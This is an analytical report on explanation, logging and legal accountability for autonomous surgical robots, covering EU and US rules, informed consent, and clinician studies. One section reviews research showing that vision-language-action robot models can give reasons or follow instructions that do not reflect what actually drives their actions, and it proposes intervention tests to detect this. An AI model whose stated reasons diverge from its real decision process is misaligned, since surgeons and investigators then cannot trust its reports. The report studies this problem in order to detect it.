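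Newer analyses of the same database are narrower. Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, found 546 events from 2017 to 2021, of which 56 per cent were hardware failures during surgery. *Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot* uses 4,568 reports from 2013 to 2023, of which 46 per cent involved harm to a patient. That share does not measure how often surgery harms patients. The reports were collected to train software that sorts them, and they must be a selection, because Alemzadeh and colleagues counted more than 5,000 reports in 2013 alone.

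Studies that count every operation give a better idea of how often teams convert. In *Exploring robotic total hysterectomies*, surgeons using the Senhance robot had 10 malfunctions in 295 operations and converted three times, mostly because of difficult anatomy. *The Hugo™ RAS system in gynecologic robotic surgery* reports six conversions (1.35 per cent), two of them after a console malfunction. Malfunction rates in the literature range from 0.4 to 4.6 per cent, according to *Robotic surgery for rectal cancer in 2026*.

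How often surgeons convert to open surgery depends heavily on the type of operation. *Comparing the Oncologic and Surgical Outcomes of Laparoscopic Versus Robotic Rectal Cancer* summarises two randomised trials of rectal cancer surgery in which surgeons converted less often with a robot than with ordinary keyhole instruments. The rates were 8.1 against 12.2 per cent in the ROLARR trial, where the difference could have been due to chance, and 1.7 against 3.9 per cent in the REAL trial.

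These rates are a poor guide to autonomous soft-tissue robots because nearly all of them come from machines that a surgeon controlled throughout. Many of the conversions happened because the surgeon judged the anatomy too difficult. An autonomous robot would meet the same anatomy and could also misread it. A low conversion rate would not prove that the robot was safe, since a team can keep the rate low by converting too late.

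Khanna and colleagues want regulators to issue guidance on monitoring autonomous robots after hospitals start using them, and on reporting their failures. The existing reporting categories would need to change, because "unintended operation" could cover a broken switch, a wrong plan that a surgeon had approved or a correct plan that the robot did not follow. A useful report would record which of these happened, which fallback layer responded and how long the team took to make the patient safe. An event recorder could supply much of that information.

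## What explanations the rules for medical AI demand, and for whom

For a medical robot, an explanation is information about why the system produced an output or took an action, in a form its recipient can use. Investigators can learn a great deal from an event recorder after an accident, but it doesn't help a surgeon who has a few seconds to approve a cut. An explanation that suits an engineer with months to study it may also be useless to a patient.

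### What the surgeon, the patient and the investigator need

In the gallbladder case, the surgeon needed an explanation before she accepted the software's mark on the wrong duct. It had to give her enough information to accept or reject the mark, such as which structures the software had identified and how often it confuses them in inflamed tissue, rather than a general account of how neural networks work.

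Patients need to know enough about the robot before an operation to decide whether they want it used. If they are injured, they also need an explanation of what happened that is clear enough for them to decide whether to complain or sue.

Investigators may work for the hospital, the manufacturer, a regulator or a court. They have time and can read technical data, but they can't recover anything the robot did not store. They need enough data to reconstruct the cause, in particular whether the mark was wrong or the blade left its path.

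European law serves these three people unequally. It gives the most to the hospital and, through it, the surgeon. The patient gets the least.

### Article 13: what the manufacturer must tell the hospital

The manufacturer's main duty to explain comes from Article 13 of the AI Act. The annotated text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its "deployer" to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The deployer of a surgical robot is normally the hospital. The manufacturer must also supply clear instructions with specified contents. For a robot like the Johns Hopkins kidney robot, the most important would be:

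- *Accuracy, and what reduces it.* The instructions for a commercial version would need a figure for how far the software typically misplaces a tumour, and the known conditions that increase the error.
- *Foreseeable risks*, including those from predictable misuse. A surgeon choosing patients would need to know, for example, which tumour shapes the vacuum cup grips badly.
- *Performance in particular groups*, where appropriate, such as patients who have had earlier surgery.
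- *Help with interpretation.* This covers whatever the hospital needs to read the output correctly, and any features the robot has for explaining it.
- *Human oversight*, meaning the measures that Article 14 requires.
- *Planned changes* to the software that the manufacturer had settled when the robot was first assessed.
- *Maintenance and logs*, including how to collect, store and read the records.

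This demanding list doesn't clearly oblige the manufacturer to explain why the software chose a particular cut. The instructions must describe the robot's explanation features only "where applicable", so a company could argue that a robot with no such features complies, as long as surgeons can interpret its marks. A court might disagree if the marks were so bare that nobody could use them appropriately.

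Instructions also describe how a robot performs in general, but a surgeon at an approval gate has to judge one plan for one patient. She can't tell from an average error of 2 mm whether today's error is 1 mm or 5 mm.

Article 13 will apply to surgical robots from 2 August 2028, but many will be exempt. Under the European Union's Digital Omnibus, the Act covers a high-risk system already on the market by that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, which might include robots made for public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

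Hospitals that use AI already have a related duty. Since February 2025, they have had to attend to their staff's AI literacy, meaning the skills to understand and use such systems. Surgeons need to know what a confidence score means, for example, to benefit from good instructions. The Omnibus weakened the literacy duty, so hospitals now only have to take measures to help staff develop these skills.

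### Article 12: what the robot must record

The European Commission's *Article 12* serves investigators by requiring that a high-risk system be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and to monitoring by the manufacturer after sale and by the hospital during use.

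Establishing who injured a patient is not one of these purposes, though logs kept for them could help. The article lists minimum contents for logs, including the identity of the people who checked the results, but only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. The Act sets no minimum for surgical robots and, as the appliedAI Institute points out, gives no specific guidance on which data to record.

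Manufacturers could therefore comply with the article in very different ways. One robot might store the camera image, the marked duct, the planned path and the actual path, while another might store only the time of each cut and any error codes. With the second log, an investigator could establish when the robot cut the bile duct but not why. A regulator could object that such a log provides too little traceability for a surgical robot, but the manufacturer could plausibly argue that it provides enough.

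The logs may also be deleted before they are needed. The Act requires manufacturers and hospitals to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. A narrowed bile duct can take longer than that to cause symptoms, and a lawsuit usually starts later still. National rules often require hospitals to keep medical records for years, but a file on the robot's computer may not count as part of the medical record.

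### Article 86 does not cover the surgical patient

The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out the Act's "right to explanation of individual decision-making". It entitles an affected person to a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer if they believe that the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. A patient whose bile duct was severed would easily meet that condition. The explanation has to cover the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

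The right to an explanation under Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which covers uses such as recruitment, marking exams, credit scoring, policing and border control. Its health-related entries are deciding who qualifies for public healthcare, pricing health insurance and triaging emergency patients. Surgery is not listed. Surgical robots are high-risk instead because they are medical devices under Annex I, so Article 86 does not cover them.

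Some medical devices could still fall under Article 86. The Omnibus confirms that a system can be both a regulated product and an Annex III use, and software that triages emergency patients might be both. Patients could then demand an explanation for being given low priority, but not for what a surgical robot did to them.

The Act also gives surgical patients no right to learn that the hospital used AI. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them, but again only for Annex III systems. A business manual hosted by Austria's social affairs ministry, Sozialministerium (2025), describes an explanation as often necessary for claiming compensation or going to court. That reasoning applies to injured surgical patients at least as well as to rejected job applicants.

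### Data protection law and a ten-euro phone contract

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already grant the right to an explanation. The Dutch research programme AlgoSoc takes this to mean mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Where such a decision is made, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

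The EU's Court of Justice explained those words in February 2025, in Case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too weak. She asked how the company had reached the rating. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the ruling:

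1. The organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used and how.
2. It may be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result.
3. Merely handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible.
4. If the organisation claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see. National law may not exclude access to trade secrets across the board.

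In the bile duct case, this would be a good explanation. The hospital would have to tell the patient which images the software had used and how it had picked out the duct. It might also have to tell him whether a clearer view would have moved the mark. The hospital would need the manufacturer's help, because it probably doesn't know these things.

The patient would have difficulty showing that the ruling covers him. The duty concerns automated decisions under Article 22 (Taylor Wessing, 2025). A surgeon accepted the plan, so the hospital can answer that the decision was not based *solely* on automated processing. The patient's one promising reply relies on an earlier case, decided in 2023, about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The Court held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision when a lender drew strongly on it. A surgeon who accepts nearly every mark within a second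 arguably draws strongly on the software. No court is known to have applied this reasoning to a surgical robot, and a judge might also doubt that placing a cut is a "decision" in the GDPR's sense.

If the hospital's argument succeeds, good supervision weakens the patient's right to an explanation, because a surgeon who studies each mark makes the decision herself and Article 22's rules on automated decisions no longer apply. Those rules are more likely to cover the blood-drawing robot Aletta, which picks a vein without a human's approval, but an ordinary needle prick hardly has an effect comparable to a legal one. The patient would probably have to suffer a more serious injury, such as nerve damage, for the rules to apply.

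European patients have a simpler right, to a copy of their medical records, which does not depend on automation. In *FT v DW* (2023), a patient who suspected his dentist of making mistakes asked for his records. The Court of Justice held that he could have a first copy free of charge, without giving a reason. The bile duct patient could use this right to get the operation's images and report, and perhaps the robot's log entries about him. He would still need an expert to explain them.

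### American rules: a little law and a lot of advice

No general American law entitles a patient or surgeon to an explanation of what a medical AI did. The binding rules mostly concern labelling. Federal regulations require a prescription device to come with the information a licensed practitioner needs to use it safely, including hazards and precautions. When the FDA authorises a new kind of device through the De Novo route, it can also set special controls, such as further labelling, that bind every later maker of that kind. These rules serve the surgeon. Patients have a federal right to copies of their medical records, but those may not include the robot's internal log.

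Congress came closest to making explanation a legal condition in its rules on clinical decision support, software that advises clinicians. Mondaq's *Ringing In The New Year With Digital Health* (2026) lists the four criteria such software must meet to be exempt from regulation as a device, including that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and that it does not analyse medical images. A robot that finds ducts through a camera does analyse images, and it cuts as well as advises, so it remains a regulated device however good its explanations are.

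Most of what the FDA has published on transparency is advice:

- *Guiding principles on transparency* (June 2024), which the FDA issued with the Canadian and British regulators. They recommend giving each audience, patients included, suitable information about a device's purpose, development, performance and, where available, its logic. They bind nobody.
- FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which is final guidance. It concerns plans in which a manufacturer describes future software changes and how it will test them. An investigator would need that history to know which version made the cut. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the agency's own statement that guidance documents create no legally enforceable responsibilities.
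- FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the document most relevant to explanations. It recommends what manufacturers should tell the agency and users about an AI-enabled device, and offers a model card, a short standard summary of what the AI does and how well. The FDA issued it in January 2025 as a draft, marked "Not for implementation".
- A discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which the FDA published on 18 August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), it suggests scaling scrutiny to a device's clinical significance and its autonomy. The paper is neither guidance nor policy, and the FDA is taking comments until 19 October.

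A manufacturer that ignores the FDA's advice may still face more questions from the agency's reviewers, but a patient cannot enforce that advice. More may follow soon. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI and surgical robots are both on the agency's guidance agenda for the 2027 fiscal year.

### What a patient must hear before consenting

The patient's best legal claim to an explanation before surgery comes from the older law of informed consent. In general, the surgeon must describe the procedure, its important risks and the reasonable alternatives. American states differ on whether the test for disclosure is what a reasonable patient would consider important or what a reasonable doctor would disclose. British courts have used a patient-centred test since *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015).

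Whether a robot's autonomy belongs on that list is unsettled. American courts have disagreed about a similar question, whether surgeons must disclose their own inexperience. In *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1996), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a jury to hear that a surgeon had not told his patient how little experience he had with her kind of brain aneurysm. In *Whiteside v. Lukson* (1997), a surgeon new to keyhole gallbladder removal had damaged a patient's bile duct, and a Washington appeal court held that the law of consent did not require him to disclose his inexperience.

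A hospital could cite *Whiteside* to argue that a robot's short track record is likewise a fact about who provides the treatment. The patient has a good answer, since a machine that chooses where to cut is part of the treatment, and surgery without it is an alternative. Even if he wins that point, he usually has to show that proper disclosure would have led to a refusal, which is hard if the robot's results are as good as a surgeon's.

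Writers on ethics want patients to be told more than courts clearly require. Khanna and colleagues want patients to be told what the robot can do, what its risks are and how much a human operator is involved. Chappell and Teven want the surgeon to explain when the automated parts happen and what she does during them. They also want her to disclose that nobody fully understands how the algorithm decides, and that it may work less well for groups missing from its training data. They doubt that true informed consent is possible for a procedure with little clinical experience behind it.

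That last doubt goes too far, because people validly consent to early trials when they know what is uncertain. The disclosure about the algorithm is honest but gives a patient little to act on. The patient would learn more from hearing how many people with an inflamed gallbladder the robot has operated on and what happened to them. Seeing examples of robotic surgery can also help. Ehsan Jazini, a spine surgeon whom Congdon interviewed, shows his patients such examples and discusses why he proposes robotic surgery.

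### Whether good results are enough

All these rules are based on the assumption that explanations are worth having, which the philosopher Alex John London challenged in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand why lithium steadies mood. Medical theories that seemed to explain a treatment have often turned out to be wrong. London concludes that careful testing is a better reason to trust a treatment than an explanation of how it works, and that insisting on explanations could deprive patients of a more accurate system.

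The usual reply, that a surgeon cannot be responsible for a plan she has no means of assessing, does not refute London on its own. A doctor who prescribes lithium is responsible for choosing it, setting the dose and monitoring the patient, but not for its chemistry. A surgeon could similarly be responsible for choosing the robot and setting it up, and the manufacturer for its plans.

The comparison with drugs does not hold at the approval step, where a surgeon decides whether a robot's plan is good. Every patient on lithium gets the same substance, but a robot makes a new plan for each patient. Suppose 10 of a robot's 1,000 plans are wrong. With only that figure, the surgeon has the same reason to accept every plan, and if she does, 10 patients are injured. Now suppose the screen also shows a warning when a second sensor disagrees with the software, which happens for 8 of the 10 wrong plans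 and 50 of the 990 right ones.

| | Plans | Wrong plans | Chance that a plan is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All plans | 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 100 |
| With a warning | 58 | 8 | About 1 in 7 |
| Without a warning | 942 | 2 | About 1 in 470 |

The warning shows her which plans to examine but not how the neural network works. London is right that she doesn't need to know how it works, but she does need evidence about the plan in front of her, which a good average result can't provide.

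If no such evidence exists, as under the kidney tumour, the surgeon's approval adds little, and designers could rely on testing instead. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in a handbook for regulatory specialists, suggests this for a fast eye-surgery robot and recommends supervising it by reviewing results for individual patients and for groups. With that approach, the surgeon needs less explanation, but investigators need better records.

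London's argument also depends on evidence that the treatment works. Lithium has been through decades of trials in patients, while the kidney robot has been tested on eight phantom tumours. A software update could also change how the robot behaves, whereas a drug's chemistry stays the same. Until soft-tissue robots have results comparable to lithium's, we can't justify going without explanations on the grounds that the robots work.

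### One cut, explained to each recipient

For the robot's cut through the cystic duct, a full set of explanations would look like this. The figures are invented.

The surgeon sees on the screen, before she accepts the cut:

- the planned cut on the live image, with labels on each duct and artery the software has identified;
- the software's confidence as a test result, for example that 3 in 100 marks with this score were on the wrong duct;
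- a warning if this patient's anatomy or the camera's view falls outside the tested conditions;
- where the blade will come to rest if she stops it halfway.

Article 13 requires manufacturers to put accuracy and known weaknesses in the instructions, but does not expressly require them on the screen.

The patient hears before the operation:

- that the robot will make the cut, and that the surgeon approves it but does not guide the blade;
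- how many patients have had this done, and how many had a bile duct injury;
- any reason why the robot might do worse in his case;
- what the alternatives are, and who will finish if the robot fails.

Consent law clearly covers the important risks and the alternatives. The rest is good practice that some courts might require.

If the robot cuts the wrong duct, the patient should also receive:

- a plain account of whether the mark or the movement was wrong, and who had approved the cut;
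- which of his images the software used, and whether a different view would have changed the mark;
- a copy of his records.

In Europe, a patient operated on by an autonomous robot can insist on a copy of their personal data. They can demand an explanation of how the robot used that data to decide on a cut, under the EU Court of Justice's ruling in C-203/22, only if a court accepts that the cut was an automated decision.

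The investigator gets from the log:

- the software version and the date of its last change;
- the images and sensor readings exactly as the software received them;
- every structure it identified, with its confidence in each;
- the planned and actual paths of the blade, with times;
- what the surgeon's screen showed, how long she looked before accepting, and any alarm or stop command.

Article 12 requires a log but not these particular entries, so a hospital that wants them should write them into the purchase contract.

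## How a surgical robot can explain itself, and whether it helps

European law requires manufacturers to describe a robot's explanation features but does not specify their design. Suppose the Johns Hopkins kidney robot has lifted a tumour with its vacuum cup and is about to make the next cut underneath. Engineers could explain that cut to the supervising surgeon in at least five ways.

### Five ways to explain one cut

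The robot already uses the first, the drawing of the planned cut that the surgeon approves. Kilmer and colleagues' software calculates the path with ordinary geometry, dividing the margin tissue into slices 3 mm apart and tracing the outline of the next one. The cutting arm then follows the path the surgeon has seen, so the drawing accurately shows where the robot will aim.

The drawing does not show how accurately the neural network has placed hidden tissue. When Kilmer and colleagues checked the network against CT scans, its margin was on average 2.3 mm too far from the tumour in one patient's model and 1.6 mm too close in another's, yet both drawings would look equally definite on the screen. The surgeon has time to study the drawing because the robot waits for her. The software takes only about a third of a second to scan the surface and infer the anatomy.

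Another technique is to show how uncertain the software is. The kidney robot's network can supply uncertainty values, although the robot didn't use them in the trials. The screen could draw a band around the tumour, wider where the estimate is less certain, so that the surgeon could see whether the cut touched the band. The band would have to miss the tumour's edge about as often as stated, for example one time in ten. The 16 comparisons with CT scans are too few to check this. They would produce one or two misses at that rate, and only about three at twice that rate.

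A narrow band can also be wrong in cases missing from the training examples, such as a tumour partly sucked into the cup or one that has grown since the CT scan.

Heat maps colour the parts of an image that most affected the software's output. One method, SmoothGrad, calculates how much a tiny change to each pixel would alter the output, then averages the results over several slightly noisy copies of the image. The kidney robot's network works from a cloud of surface points, so its map would colour those points, which do not cover the hidden part of the tumour. If the map highlighted a fold of surgical drape, the surgeon would have good reason to reject the plan. If it highlighted the rim of the cut, she would learn that the rim had mattered, but not why, or whether the software had estimated the tumour's depth correctly. She could look at the map in a second, but interpreting it would take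 much longer.

Readable rules, such as those that move the robot through its 15 fixed states, explain the order of events and the number of cuts. The surgeon can study the rules before the operation and then needs only the name of the current state during it. But one state runs the neural network, and the rules don't explain how the network reached its estimate.

Finally, the robot could explain the cut in words, but long explanations take too much time. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave radiologists step-by-step explanations that averaged 189 words. At 240 words a minute, reading one takes about 47 seconds. Doing so before each of the robot's ten or so cuts would add nearly eight minutes, during which the kidney may have no blood supply.

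Live commentary is shorter. *SurgOnAir* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that describes surgical video as it arrives. In clips where the tool or action changed, the model had a 68.4 per cent success rate at naming the new one within 1.5 seconds, compared with 27.3 per cent for a general medical model. The kidney robot's needle could cut 3 mm in that time. The commentary also describes what is happening but not why. He, Zhou and colleagues trained the model on surgeons' spoken narration, keeping the sentences about actions and removing those that explained them. The model doesn't predict the next action either, so it could not tell a surgeon what she was about to approve.

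### Robots designed to be readable

The kidney robot combines readable rules with a neural network that nobody can read. In *Design for Interpretability* (2021), Fiazza and Fiorini argue that safety-critical robots should be interpretable throughout. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. A supervising surgeon often has no better information than the machine, so she cannot check its decisions in a meaningful way and ends up trusting them.
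2. She should therefore not have to answer for decisions that designers have given to the machine. The designers and certifiers should.
3. This division works only if everyone knows where the machine's part begins and ends. An *assume-guarantee contract* can fix the boundary by stating what the machine guarantees and under what conditions.
4. After a failure, investigators must be able to trace the error to a particular decision, which is hard if a neural network made it in a way that nobody can follow.

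For the kidney cut, a contract might guarantee that the needle stays at least 3 mm from the tumour if the camera has a clear view and the tumour has not changed since the scan. The surgeon would be responsible for keeping the view clear. She would step in if the robot visibly broke its guarantee, but she would not have to guess whether the estimate of the hidden tumour was right.

Fiazza and Fiorini distinguish two ways to make a system interpretable. Engineers can build a black box and then add a tool to probe it, such as a heat map, or they can build the system from parts that people understand. They prefer the second, and would restrict neural networks to combining such parts. They would allow black boxes as temporary aids during development. For certification, they would also want to know in advance which behaviour the robot falls back on in each error condition.

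They think people supervise best at intervals, when something prompts them, so they don't expect the surgeon to watch continuously. Instead, the robot should alert her to a specific problem. Its explanation would then be short and arrive when she needed it.

Their paper presents an argument but no experiment, and researchers who build learning robots have the strong counterargument that living tissue varies too much for engineers to write a rule for every case. According to the abstract of *SRT-H*, the paper on the gallbladder robot that plans in words, both logic-based methods and conventional end-to-end learning have difficulty with long tasks on variable tissue.

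The kidney experiments support this reply. The simpler version of that robot assumed that the tumour moved rigidly with the vacuum cup. That assumption is easy to understand, but it was false, and that version failed every time. In the comparison with CT scans, a similar assumption misplaced the tumour's centre by 6.29 mm on average, about three times the neural network's error. A ban on black boxes would have excluded the neural network that found the tumour. Readability did help with diagnosis, since the researchers could attribute the failures to stretched tissue.

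Designers can mix the two approaches, and Fiazza and Fiorini's proposed certification process leaves some room for this because it includes independent checks on conclusions the robot draws from data. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes a robot that controls the surgeon's view. The robot learned to recognise the stage of the operation, the instruments and the tissue, but it chooses its actions using what the paper calls transparent logic. In living subjects, it assisted throughout complete soft-tissue operations and gave a consistently better view than a human assistant. But a bad camera movement does little harm, so this success doesn't show that the same mixture would be safe for cutting.

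When a robot makes a cut, the case for readable rules is strongest for irreversible steps, such as closing the scissors, and the case for machine learning is strongest for recognising tissue, where a rule that engineers can read may be wrong.

### What SRT-H's instructions explain

SRT-H's high-level policy generates short instructions that resemble explanations. The low-level policy receives them before it moves the robot, so they are an input to the movement, unlike a running commentary or a justification written afterwards.

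The instruction alone doesn't determine the movement, because the low-level policy also uses camera images to set the exact path and the point where a clip closes. An instruction to clip the duct is also no evidence that the tube in view is the right duct, since the software could give the same instruction after mistaking the common bile duct for the cystic duct.

The surgeon's screen could also mislead her if it showed both the task instruction and the corrective instruction but not the flag that selects between them, because only the selected instruction would affect the movement.

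The low-level policy may also have learned to infer the next task from the image. *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset that closely matches the description of SRT-H's training recordings, divides the clipping and cutting stage into 17 tasks. If surgeons perform those tasks in much the same order each time, the policy could predict most of what comes next from the image alone. For example, a duct with all its clips in place is ready to be cut, whatever the instruction is. The robot could then perform perfectly even if its instructions had little influence, and the surgeon would find out only when she asked for something unexpected.

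Other robots behave this way. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested four robot control models that take instructions in words. They kept the scene the same but changed the instruction to name a different object within reach. In simulation, the robots still went for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3 per cent of trials, and for the newly named one in 0.5 to 13 per cent. On real robots, two of the models successfully handled the original object in 74.2 and 90.8 per cent of trials, and the new one in 5.8 and 3.3 per cent.

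The models did process the instructions. Jiang and colleagues could read the newly named object from the models' internal signals with high accuracy, and replacing the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence reduced success, in one set of tasks from 98 to 11.7 per cent. A researcher inspecting these signals could therefore find the correct target while the arm reached for something else.

These robots moved household objects. SRT-H may follow instructions better, because its recordings of deliberate mistakes and recoveries showed it different instructions in similar scenes. Its videos show the clip applier changing course after a corrective instruction, but the camera image also changes, so the videos alone can't establish that the instruction caused the change of course.

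### Testing whether a stated reason is the real one

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call reasoning *functional* if it improves the robot's performance and *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the action. They studied self-driving cars that write out a reason before they steer. In 200 examples, a person compared the reasons given before and after training meant to improve the driving. The steering often got better even when the reasons had not improved or did not fit the scene.

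Checking that a reason agrees with the action is therefore not enough. Foutter and colleagues point out that a system could compute its action by one route and produce a consistent explanation by another. To test for faithfulness, researchers have to intervene. If they overwrite "keep lane" with "turn right", the car should turn right. If the car changes lanes because of a fallen tree and they edit the tree out of the image, it should drive straight on.

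The same tests would work for a gallbladder robot, on organs outside the body.

| What the researchers change | What should happen if the stated reason is the real one | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction names the artery instead of the duct, with the same image | The clip applier goes to the artery | It still goes to the duct |
| An unrelated sentence replaces the instruction | The robot stops or performs poorly | It carries on as before |
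| The image no longer contains the feature that the robot gave as its reason | The robot changes its plan | The plan stays the same |

Small differences need a comparison, because many robot models include some randomness and don't move identically twice. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) studies robots that first plan a series of points and then move. It compares the change caused by altering a point with the change caused by running the robot again with fresh random noise. If the first is no larger than the second, the altered plan has had no detectable effect. The paper also measures how much the plan helps:

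*U* = success rate with the plan − success rate with the plan erased

If a robot succeeded 95 per cent of the time with its plan and 94 per cent without it, *U* would be only 1 percentage point, and the plan would be a poor explanation of the robot's success. According to the paper, neither measure is proof by itself, since a plan can, for example, change the movement without improving it.

The website for *SRT-H* describes an experiment similar to the second measure. The researchers removed the corrective instructions and compared success, duration and recovery from mistakes, which tests whether corrections are useful. To test whether a particular instruction controlled a particular movement, they would have to swap it for another that was equally possible in the same scene.

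A robot that passes these tests can still misunderstand an instruction. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) notes that its experiments show whether language influences the action, not whether the model interprets the language correctly. For example, changing "duct" to "artery" might send the clip applier to a different place that is still not the artery. The robot may also carry out a sound plan badly. *Do What You Say* (2025) reports that most failures in its tests happened because the part that generates movement did not execute the written plan. A surgeon would therefore still have to watch the instrument after approving a faithful and sensible statement.

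### Whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

An explanation can be faithful and still not help the person who reads it. The experiments described here tested people diagnosing illness from images or written cases, not surgeons supervising a robot. No instrument was moving, and the participants usually had more time than a supervising surgeon would.

Jabbour and colleagues published the best-known of these studies in *JAMA* in December 2023. According to The Hospitalist, they randomly assigned 226 hospital clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. Each clinician viewed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some predictions came from systematically biased models.

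Good AI predictions with explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy 4.4 percentage points above baseline, while biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, according to pslhub's summary, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points when explanations accompanied the biased predictions (*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, 2026). Those explanations should have revealed the bias, because they showed the AI using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80 (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*).

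Newer evidence on heat maps is also discouraging. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Working alone, they were right 82.5 per cent of the time. This rose to 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction and 88.5 per cent with a prediction and a SmoothGrad heat map, but the last gain was too small to rule out chance. The surgeons were also reading scans rather than approving cuts.

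*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) compared several kinds of explanation, showing each physician one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis with each kind. Physicians accepted about half of the incorrect AI diagnoses. Heat maps led to the most false diagnoses. The best combination was a box around the suspicious area with a written report, but 32 per cent of diagnoses made with it were still false and another 20 per cent were partly false. This ranking is less reliable than the overall acceptance rate because each method was tested on so few cases.

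Written reasoning has produced better results. Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, either alone or with one of three kinds of output from the language model GPT-4. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

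Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explanations help physicians catch the model's errors, but their other results make this doubtful. The model itself was right more often when it wrote out its reasoning step by step (80 per cent of cases) than when it gave a short answer (75 per cent). Among cases where all the kinds of output were equally correct, the benefit was no longer significant, although this restriction also removed cases where help might have mattered most. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, the step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference to how often radiologists accepted the mistake (30.4 per cent of the time, against 30.6 for the short answer). When the model gave a ranked list of five possible diagnoses and its first choice was wrong, radiologists followed that choice 80 per cent of the time.

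Supporting evidence can also make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent with AI help. The paper then separates advice with a supporting citation from advice without one.

| | Without a supporting citation | With a supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Physician was wrong and adopted correct advice | 34% | 77% |
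| Physician was right and resisted wrong advice | 92% | 35% |

If the citations caused these changes, they led physicians to correct 43 more of every 100 wrong answers but to abandon 57 more of every 100 right ones. They would help overall only if there were at least four situations in which the AI could correct physicians for every three in which it could mislead them. The two groups of answers may have differed in other ways, so citations may not explain the whole gap. The second row matters more for a surgeon at an approval gate, because her job is to reject bad plans.

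Experience may offer some protection against automation bias. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on skin disease by Xu and colleagues, in which explanations increased this bias among lay people, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. The paper also concludes that nearly every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but does not necessarily help them tell good advice from bad.

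These results favour giving the surgeon something to check, such as a second sensor's reading, over a fluent explanation from software that may repeat its own mistake. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* tested clinicians by showing them false explanations, made by shuffling real ones, without warning. A similar experiment could show surgeons plans for a phantom kidney, some of which would lead into the tumour. Different groups would see the plans with a real explanation, a shuffled one, a second sensor's reading or nothing. Researchers could then measure how many bad plans each group rejected, how many good ones it rejected by mistake and how long each decision took.

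### An event recorder for surgery

After an injury, a generated explanation is weak evidence because it comes from the same software that investigators suspect. An event recorder stores the software's inputs and the robot's actions. Fiazza and Fiorini want investigators to be able to use such a log to reconstruct the robot's decisions and confirm what information it gave the surgeon, and when. They argue that nobody can substantiate a claim of harm without the data needed for safe decisions during the operation.

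The kidney robot's control rates suggest how often a recorder should take each reading. A recorder for that robot could work as follows.

| Signal | Rate | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Position, speed and motor effort of the cutting arm | 500 times a second, the arm's control rate | Whether the needle left its path, and when |
| The same for the vacuum arm | 125 times a second, the arm's control rate | Whether the tumour was being pulled at that moment |
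| Cutting current | 500 times a second | Whether the needle was live |
| Operating video and the surgeon's screen | 30 frames a second | What was visible to the surgeon |
| Surface scan, estimated anatomy and plan | In full, for every plan | Whether the plan was already wrong |
| Approvals, alarms and stop commands | Every event, to the millisecond | Who or what acted first |

The program that manages the operation runs only ten times a second, which is too slow for a log. An arm moving through free space at 60 mm per second would travel 6 mm between entries, compared with 0.12 mm at 500 entries a second. The arms can stop within 0.008 seconds, so the slower log might not show whether the needle entered the tumour before or after the surgeon stopped it.

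The cutting current needs its own sensor because the software does not control the generator, so a log of software commands would not show when current was flowing. All the signals also need a shared clock so that investigators can put them in order.

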